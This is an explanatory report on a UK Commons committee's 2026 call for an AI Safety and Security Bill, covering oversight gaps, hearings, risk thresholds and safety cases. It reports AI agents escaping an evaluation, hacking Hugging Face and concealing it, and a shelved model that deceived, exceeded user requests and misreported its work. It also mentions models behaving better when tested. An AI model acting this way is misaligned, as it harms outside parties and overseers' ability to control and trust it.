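# The Commons committee's call for a UK AI Safety and Security Bill

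## The committee, its report and how Britain oversees advanced AI today

*Guardrails for growth* (2026) is a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne, identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and calls on the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill (a draft law) in the next parliamentary session. A session usually lasts about a year and opens with the King's Speech, which lists the Bills the government plans to put to Parliament. No Act of Parliament currently governs the safety of these models, and the government tests them only when their developers agree.

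The committee agreed the report on 10 November 2026 and published it on 18 November as HC 689, the Eleventh Report of Session 2026–27. Its printed title is *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, but the committee launched it as "Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe". The committee had opened its inquiry with a hearing on 13 October, only four weeks before it agreed the text. The notice of the inquiry, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), described a long-term investigation that would stay open as individual pieces of work concluded. HC 689 is the first report from the inquiry and deals mainly with what the government could do at home in the short and medium term. Alongside the report, the committee called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which it wants the UK to help secure in 2027, when the UK holds the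 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

The "growth" in the title points to the committee's economic argument that people and businesses will take up AI only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The £38 billion corresponds to the top of that range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion. These estimates do not measure how far a safety law would raise trust or adoption, so that part of the argument needs separate evidence.

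### What a select committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department and makes recommendations, which the government need not accept. This one covers the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its powers come mainly from Standing Order No. 152, the Commons rule for departmental committees, which lets it send for documents, question witnesses and publish reports. Joint committees, which draw members from both Houses of Parliament, work in much the same way. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) two months before HC 689. It too can require written evidence and appoint specialist advisers.

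The committee cannot make law, order a company to change a model, or compel ministers to answer on time. The government normally has two months to respond to a report, so its response to HC 689 is due by 18 January 2027. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 17 November.

A committee's influence therefore depends largely on publicity and repeated questioning. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will track its recommendations, return to unanswered questions and check the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence. Its chair can also question the prime minister at the Liaison Committee, alongside the chairs of other select committees. Byrne used its session on 30 November to ask Andy Burnham about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe, and published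 the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. Labour members could have carried the report without the other parties, so the mixed membership alone does not prove cross-party agreement. Readers can check for disagreement in the formal minutes printed with the report, which record any division (a formal vote) and name the members on each side.

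### Frontier AI and the AI Security Institute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four developers that sent representatives to the October hearing, all work on these models. The committee contrasts these models with conventional tools, which perform a specific task. A regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool diagnoses accurately, but no single check like that exists for a model that can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs. Its developer may not know everything it can do when it goes on sale.

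The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, compared the cyber capabilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can copy, run and alter them. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Cyber capabilities that only a few companies' models have today may therefore be available to anyone within a year. The comparison did not cover other capabilities.

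Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to concentrate on advanced AI safety in the public interest. AISI's main role is to test new types of model for potentially harmful capabilities, before and after release. It also advises ministers and does research, including a study of how conversational AI persuades people and joint work with Google DeepMind. On 29 November 2026, its directors sent the prime minister the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages that Burnham read to the Liaison Committee, they warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but stressed how uncertain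 they were.

AISI is a directorate of a government department, not a regulator. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to give AISI access and can set terms on which version the testers see and for how long. AISI then runs its tests and reports what it found, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. A regulator would have statutory powers, set out in an Act of Parliament, to make demands that companies must obey, and could back those demands with penalties.

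Often the two arrangements would produce the same result, because a developer that wants a second opinion will cooperate anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is worried about the cases where the results would differ. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of an incident, or any action when public and company assessments of a model conflict. If AISI concluded that a model gave dangerous help with cyber-attacks but the developer judged the risk acceptable, AISI could argue with the company and warn ministers, but it could not delay the release.

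The committee credits AISI's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants the government to protect both. A Bill that gave AISI enforcement powers could make companies more guarded, because they may share more with a body that cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The government could instead give the new powers to a separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser, but the regulator would then depend on expertise it did not employ.

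### Who is responsible in government

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham, the new prime minister, broke the department up. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Online safety went to the department for culture and media. The business department gained science and innovation and took its present name, and Jonathan Reynolds was appointed to run it (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026).

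The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and holds a post in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), carries both departments' names. Burnham will himself chair a new Cabinet committee on AI above them, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

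These changes mean that the select committee formally examines the business department, while AISI and AI strategy, the subjects of much of HC 689, are now in the Cabinet Office. This has not stopped the committee from examining them in practice, since AISI and senior officials gave evidence in October. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), another committee chair, Chi Onwurah of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient. The Cabinet Office seems more likely to take on a frontier AI Bill because it is responsible for AI strategy, though either department could do so because Narayan has a post in both.

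### The law as it stands

Existing British law applies to AI. An employer that uses software to choose whom to discipline must still obey discrimination law, and a company that trains a system on personal data must obey data protection law. Rules for particular sectors also apply to AI used in them. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the overall picture "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, and no single body coordinates them. The committee also objected that "the law does not target those who actually create and shape the systems", and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to spot a risk.

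That criticism came from a human rights inquiry, which used examples such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners, but it applies more strongly to frontier AI. Most of the laws above apply when somebody uses a system in a way that affects a person. None sets general safety conditions that a developer must meet before training or releasing a frontier model.

The government has promised rules of this kind since Labour's 2024 election manifesto but has not introduced them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does allow ministers to make regulations on AI safety without a further Act. According to Rough, these powers relate particularly to harms from illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used them by October 2026. Because of that focus, the powers look like a weak basis for a general regime for testing and releasing AI, which would need clear authority from Parliament.

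The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is separate from the bill the committee wants. The Prime Minister's Office says it will tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would help a hospital or water company withstand an attack by an AI system. They are aimed at the organisations that have to defend themselves, and the measures the government lists do not include a general duty on AI developers to prove their models safe.

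The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A Bill could still set conditions on what those firms do or sell in Britain, but it would have much less control over training abroad or over open-weight models that British users download from foreign websites.

### The ten gaps and the five approaches

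The committee numbers its gaps from I to X, but not in the order of a model's development and use. A company first trains a model, then tests it and uses it internally, and later releases it to the public, though some models are never released. The table lists each gap with the stage where it matters most.

| Gap | What is missing or too weak | Stage of a model's life |
|---|---|---|
| I | Definitions of acceptable harm, and risk thresholds beyond which a model needs extra safeguards or may not be released | All stages |
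| II | Statutory powers to obtain access to models | Mainly before release |
| III | Independent verification of developers' safety claims | Before release, and again when a model changes |
| IV | Controls on training, containment and internal deployment | Training and use inside the company |
| V | Safety evidence before release | The decision to release |
| VI | Mandatory reporting of incidents | All stages |
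| VII | Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Release and afterwards |
| VIII | Safeguards for irreversible release, such as the publication of a model's weights | The moment of release |
| IX | Liability and redress | After harm has occurred |
| X | Protection for whistleblowers | All stages, above all before release |

Containment, in gap IV, refers to the technical limits that are meant to keep an AI system inside the environment where its developer trains or tests it. Containment accounts for much of the report's urgency. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal evaluation, reached the internet, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The harm to an outside company occurred during a test, so a law that applied only once a model reached the market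 would not have covered it.

Most of the ten gaps arise before a model is released to the public, the stage that existing law covers least. The gaps also depend on one another. An official assessing a developer's safety evidence under gap V needs a threshold from gap I to judge it by, as does a minister who has to justify stopping a model under gap VII. Giving testers access to models without requiring incidents to be reported would leave them unaware of failures that occurred after testing. A law that addressed several gaps could therefore provide little protection if it left out the one on which the others relied.

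The committee thinks five interlocking approaches may be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and international cooperation leading to a convention. One Bill could not deliver all of this, because a convention needs the consent of other states, so the committee asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation will work together.

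## What the committee heard and how far it supports a new law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with three panels, starting an hour apart. Researchers spoke first, among them former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of four developers followed, and a director of AISI and two senior civil servants came last. This order let MPs put the researchers' allegations to the companies the same afternoon. The timetable gave each company about fifteen minutes, including questions, to explain what kind of law it would accept.

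### The former employees

Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, appeared before the committee with Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher, and Geoffrey Irving, co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. Kokotajlo made the broadest charge, that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them.

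Kokotajlo described feeling pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and alleged that some internal research and forecasts were never released because people inside the company objected. Adler recalled resistance at OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous". He left in late 2024, almost two years before the hearing, and accepted that the culture might have changed since.

Both men had direct knowledge of these points. Kokotajlo had told US senators two weeks earlier that part of his job was to forecast the future of AI (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), so he was well placed to know what happened to OpenAI's forecasts. The charge against the whole industry is a judgement about several companies, but the inside knowledge that the two men described to MPs came from one of them. Koopman also reported that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee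 who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. That figure is one person's estimate, and it reached MPs second-hand.

Kokotajlo's views on timing are also opinion, and he presents them that way. He told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) by automating AI research itself, and that he "personally would guess" a 50% chance of this automation by the end of 2028. The trend toward automation has better support than the date. In the letter that Burnham quoted to Byrne, AISI's directors said that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, but they left open how far this would go.

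The narrow claims matter more than the broad one for drafting a Bill. If a company can hold back its own research on risk, outsiders who rely on what it publishes will have an incomplete record, whether the danger is large or small. That is a reason to let someone outside the company examine the evidence, and to give legal protection to staff who disclose it. Adler conceded that OpenAI's culture may well have improved, but MPs had little beyond the company's own account to judge by, which is another reason for outside scrutiny. Still, the recollections of two people who left the same company cannot show how common such pressure is, or whether it ever led to the release of an unsafe model.

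The first panel seems to have shaped the report's central factual claim. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that frontier AI is advancing faster than "our ability to manage its risks", and its footnote cites several answers from oral evidence, numbered between 6 and 23. Those answers probably came in the first hour, when the critics were speaking. AISI, which tests the models, gave the claim some support in a later letter. But anyone drafting a Bill would also want measurements, such as how often safeguards fail under test and whether that rate is rising or falling. According to Rough, experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

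### The four developers

Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith and OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, both heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The other two witnesses on the panel were Rob Sherman, Meta's vice-president for global policy, and Owen Larter, a senior director at Google DeepMind. Policy staff can say what legislation their employers would support, but they are less useful witnesses on what a particular test found or why a release went ahead, because other people run the tests and decide on releases.

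Three weeks before the hearing, the committee published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which listed questions the companies might be asked about two of the ten gaps. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. Another was whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour, systems getting round their safeguards, unauthorised replication, and evidence that human control may be failing.

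OpenAI and Anthropic urged MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by Wired. InternetUA gave no details of the rules the two companies wanted and did not report a position for Google DeepMind or Meta. The next day, Byrne said in the notice from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed.

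A general call for regulation settles neither of the committee's questions. A company could support mandatory testing but want to choose the tester, or accept incident reporting only for harm that has already reached the public. It could also favour a law mainly because it expects a mild one. There is some reason to believe OpenAI and Anthropic, since the duties would fall on them and they could have argued for the voluntary system. But large developers can absorb compliance costs that would hurt smaller rivals, so their support is weaker evidence that a law would be good for the industry as a whole. Clause-by-clause written answers to the two questions would help a drafter more than another hour of oral evidence.

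The same four companies had faced similar questions from New York's city council eight days earlier. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that they could not tell the council how big the risk from AI is. Former insiders at that hearing warned of humanity losing control of AI. Because the companies know their models best, a legislator could take their uncertainty as grounds for requiring evidence of safety before release. It is also a reason not to write a precise limit on the probability of catastrophe into an Act, because nobody could show whether a model met it.

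### The officials

The last panel consisted of Henry de Zoete of AISI; Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office; and Alexandra Jones, the business department's director general for science, innovation and growth. Byrne summed up their evidence by saying that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

This is the best-supported finding of the hearing. Officials had no obvious reason to make their own government look less prepared than it was, and a journalist had reached much the same view five days earlier. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described ministers presenting Britain as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Some of the delay may simply be due to reorganisation. AISI and AI strategy had moved to the Cabinet Office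 only in July, and a new team often reopens decisions that the old one had nearly made.

No minister sat on the panel, although Narayan had given a speech on AI safety in London the day before. Civil servants can report that ministers have not decided, but they cannot commit the government to a Bill or explain political disagreements about one. Their evidence shows that the government had no settled plan in October, but not whether the right plan is a single Bill, amendments to existing laws, or stronger voluntary agreements. Ministers' later statements are relevant to that choice.

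### Who was missing, and how much was in writing

Nobody on the three panels represented a business that buys AI, a trade union, an insurer or an existing regulator. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, and the Chinese developers of open-weight models were also absent. The committee singles out these models as easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A British committee can do little to make a foreign company attend, but the gap matters because MPs questioned only the developers willing to come.

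Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was also absent; his name is not on the committee's list for the 13th. Koopman (2026) understood in September that Parliament had invited him to give evidence (*Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). He testified in New York on 5 October.

The committee had earlier evidence to draw on. On 8 July, when it was still called the Business and Trade Committee, it questioned three ministers, including Narayan, in the final panel of its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). That inquiry was about work and growth, and it ended before the Hugging Face break-in became the main example of a containment failure.

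Written evidence could have filled some of the gaps, since it lets organisations answer at length and attach data. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised targeted calls for it on particular questions rather than opening with a general call. The report's list of published written evidence fits on one page. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took longer over its inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). It had reached question 99 by 25 February 2026 and did not report until September.

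A quick inquiry is useful when the technology changes every few months. But on 14 October, the day after the first hearing, Byrne announced that the inquiry would "propose the new rules Britain needs". The committee had evidently already decided that Britain needed new rules, and it spent the next four weeks working out which ones. The report is therefore better evidence of what a law might contain than of whether one is necessary.

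The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also used evidence from outside its hearings. Smith (2026), in *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation*, reported that MI5 named the misuse of AI as a potential threat to national security on the afternoon that the companies testified. The committee cites the speech by MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, as evidence that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. McCallum can draw on secret intelligence that no company or campaigner has, but that secrecy also makes his claim hard for MPs to check. Evidence that rogue actors are interested in a weapon also falls well short of showing that they could make one.

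The committee also knows of evidence it has not seen. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, produced a report on how far AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. Byrne, the committee's chair, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company declined on 4 December, saying the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up the work of other AI developers. Byrne replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and writing that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns about developers putting competition before public safety.

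Another reading is possible, because someone worried about a race between AI companies would also want to keep methods that speed up AI research away from competitors. That is a reason not to publish the text, but a weak reason not to show it to a few MPs in confidence. The dispute concerns the same subject on which Kokotajlo could offer only a personal guess. More than three weeks after agreeing its report, the committee was still asking a company for some of the best available evidence, and the company was deciding how much of it to share.

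### The £400 billion

The report opens with economic growth, although the hearing was about danger. Besides the £38 billion a year, the committee says AI could make the economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years". This figure also comes from the top of the OECD's range, which is 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

The committee says it worked from current GDP. If a 1.3% rise in output adds £38 billion in a year, output must be about £2.9 trillion (£38 billion ÷ 0.013). Compounded over ten years, an extra 1.3% a year raises output by 13.8% (1.013¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.138), or about £400 billion. The same method gives a ten-year figure for the bottom of the range.

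| Extra productivity growth | Extra output in the first year | Extra annual output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year | £12 billion | £120 billion |
| 1.3 points a year | £38 billion | £400 billion |

AI's boost to annual output would grow by £38 billion every year, so that by the tenth year annual output would be £400 billion higher than without AI. The committee's description of the £38 billion as extra output "each year" can mislead, because it can be read as a fixed yearly bonus that adds up to £400 billion over the decade.

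The conversion also assumes that total hours worked stay the same. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so output growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours. If AI reduced total hours by 0.3% a year, the top of the range would add about 1 percentage point to output growth instead of 1.3, or £29 billion in the first year instead of £38 billion.

### Would safety rules raise adoption?

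A Bill would raise growth in the way the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects only if safety rules made people trust AI more and greater trust led them to use it more. The committee says in its second paragraph that the benefits of AI depend on trust, but it cites no source for this. The paragraph's only footnote is for the next sentence, on the pace of frontier AI.

Rules might well raise trust, since people board aircraft partly because they believe somebody else has inspected them. But the committee's proposal for mandatory incident reporting could lower public confidence in the short run, even as the systems became safer, because it would reveal failures that companies now keep to themselves. A survey taken a year after the law came into force might then make a successful law look like a failure. A fairer test would follow the same firms for several years and compare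 them with similar firms in a country that had not changed its law.

There are other reasons why more trust in AI might not lead to more use. A firm may hold back because AI costs too much, its staff lack the skills or nobody has found a good use for it, and a frontier safety law would change none of these. The effect of a law also depends on what people distrust. A hospital manager choosing software to write up consultations wants to know whether it records the right dose, which rules against helping to make biological weapons do not address. The committee's case is stronger for AI agents that act inside a company's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face gave businesses a practical reason to ask whether a developer can contain its agents, and a credible outside check might persuade some businesses to use them.

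Regulation could also slow adoption if developers released models later in Britain or withheld them. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer said that the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe, "where regulation has damaged innovation", but argued that regulation and growth are compatible (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Neither statement gives a size for the effect, and even a small effect would matter. If a law moved growth a tenth of the way up the OECD range, from 0.4 to 0.49 points a year, annual output would be about £27 billion higher after ten years. A law that slowed growth by the same 0.09 points would lower it by about the same amount.

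The report also makes a growth argument that does not depend on public trust. The committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that test AI systems and vouch for them. It cites two academics, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, who gave evidence in April to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The mechanism is easier to follow here. A law that required independent checks would oblige developers to pay for them, and British testing firms would gain customers and experience. The committee does not estimate the size of this market, and exports would depend on whether foreign governments and buyers accepted a British assessment in place of their own.

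## Defining unacceptable risk and proving safety before release

Britain has no legal definition of unacceptable risk from an AI model, and no rule that developers must show a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists these as gaps I and V. On gap I, it wants the government to define the harms and the acceptable risks, and says ministers who answer to Parliament must make the decision, informed by research. On gap V, it objects to the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and wants developers to have that evidence ready beforehand. The committee's summary doesn't give a figure for the harm or a format for the evidence, which a Bill would need.

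On 30 November, in the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham announced four principles: control at every level, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". They fill neither gap, and none of them sets a level of risk at which a model must stay off the market.

### Which models the law would cover

California and the European Union both start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. Compute is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it in advance and know whether the law will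 apply.

Compute is also an input, and the same amount yields more capability every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years (10²⁶ ÷ 3³). It would be just as dangerous but would fall below both the Californian and European thresholds. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it, by giving it better tools or better software for planning its work. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both laws, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's capability.

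A rule based on measured capability is closer to what Parliament cares about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. If the developer runs that test, it decides whether it is regulated. A rule based on company size is easy to check and spares start-ups, but it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model, or a developer that earns little because it gives its models away.

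A Bill could combine these measures by requiring developers to test any model above a fairly low compute threshold, which ministers could adjust. The test results would determine whether the full duties applied, and ministers could add any model that AISI found to be as capable as those already covered. The Bill would also have to define when an updated model counts as a new one. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, having shelved a version in between. If every version needed a full set of evidence, some might be replaced before the assessment was finished, so small updates would need a shorter procedure.

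### Where to write the threshold, and what it should measure

Changing an Act usually takes another Act. Ministers can change regulations more quickly, and Parliament can approve or reject these but not normally amend them. A regulator can revise a code of practice faster still, though breaching a code is usually only evidence that a company has broken the law. The committee wants decisions on risk to be accountable to Parliament and regulation to be flexible enough to keep pace with the technology. One way to get both is to define the unacceptable level of harm in the Act, list the dangerous capabilities in regulations and set out the test methods in a code.

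The middle layer is the weak point of that arrangement, because a Bill that left thresholds to regulations could pass and then change nothing if ministers never made them. Ministers had likewise not used their powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 when Rough wrote in October. Parliament could guard against such inaction by setting a deadline for the first regulations and writing a default threshold into the Act that would apply until ministers replaced it.

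The threshold could concern the severity of a harm, its probability, or what a model can do. OpenAI's own documents show how much a severity threshold is a matter of choice. Its governance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, close to the definition in SB 53. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy, reserves "severe harm" for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher. OpenAI says that a high threshold keeps attention on the worst risks and that its safeguards also cover lesser ones. No experiment could show which threshold is correct, which supports the committee's view that elected politicians should set it.

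The decision to release a model should depend on how likely a disaster is as well as how severe it would be, because almost any general-purpose tool could conceivably contribute to one. British guidance on industrial safety uses both measures. Since 2001 the Health and Safety Executive has treated the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a frequency for a frontier model.

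Developers therefore use capability as a stand-in for harm. In OpenAI's governance framework, a model reaches the highest cyber tier if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An assessor can test for that capability, but estimating the deaths or damage that would follow still requires judgement. Regulations that listed capabilities would need to state the reasoning behind that judgement so that Parliament could challenge it.

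### The burden of proof and the safety case

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether it can be released. A poorly tested model can go on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. British law has a precedent for requiring proof of safety from the developer. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to do everything reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. OpenAI already applies a version of this rule to itself, and says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

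The burden of proof has to come with a realistic standard, since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm. A Bill could require a developer to show that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would also need to set a time limit for the regulator's decision, or an understaffed regulator could keep a useful model off the market by not deciding.

The usual way to meet such a standard is a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A safety case takes the kind of material found in a system card, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards, and arranges it as an argument for one claim, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

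*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out several arguments a developer could use to show that its new chatbot will not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. For a weaker model, the developer could argue that the system lacks the ability, citing trials in which novices with the chatbot did no better than novices without it. For a more capable model, it would have to show that its safeguards work, perhaps with records of experts trying and failing to get round them. If the model can act on its own, the developer also needs grounds for believing that it will not use a dangerous ability unprompted.

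That last argument is the hardest to support, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on this problem and includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and Apollo Research. A complete case would also list the model version, the intended users, the assumptions behind the case, and the discoveries that would invalidate it.

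### What California and the EU require

Companies began publishing their own safety policies in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted twelve published policies. SB 53 and the EU's rules have since turned much of this practice into legal duties. The EU's code of practice is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

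| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others |
| Harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with no fixed toll |
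| Standing document | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it | Signatories write a framework for the Commission and publish a summary where necessary |
| Evidence at release | A public report, with a summary of the risk assessment from large developers | A model report to the Commission's AI Office |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |

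The European duties require more evidence. A developer following the code has to explain to a public body why the remaining risk is acceptable. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training or new integrations raise the risk. California relies more on public disclosure and on holding large developers to their own published promises.

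Neither regime sets an official limit on acceptable risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but does not forbid a company to release a model that poses one. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May covers both laws in a single document. A British law copied from either would therefore require little change from the company. It would also leave most of gap I open, because the committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable. Copying the EU's model report would do more to close gap V.

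### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

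Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had chosen to release that predecessor with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A British law that listed only dangerous capabilities would have covered GPT-6 Astra but might not have covered the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The regulations would also need to cover a model's conduct, including whether it stays within limits and accurately reports its actions.

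A statutory threshold might still have allowed GPT-6.1 to be released. Many steps separate a model that misreports its work from an incident that kills 50 people, and a developer that wanted to release the model could have argued that nobody had shown one would lead to the other. OpenAI's standard was probably stricter than this kind of severity test would have been. A Bill should therefore set a minimum standard and leave companies free to withhold a model for their own reasons.

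The larger differences are in who sets the threshold and who sees the evidence. Jain's explanation compared two models but gave no threshold, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or what its successor had to achieve. A legal threshold would have been public before the tests began, and an official would have seen the results whatever the company decided. OpenAI also could not have changed the threshold alone. In August it was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra approached the critical cyber level, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new rules may not be weaker, and the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. But a company that sets its own limits can relax them when a valuable product is about to exceed one.

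### Can anyone measure the risk well enough?

The main objection to legislating now is that the science is not ready. AISI's directors admitted this uncertainty to the prime minister, and OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the safety case method in 2024 as still at an early stage.

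Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result covers only the situations tested, and criminals will look for others.

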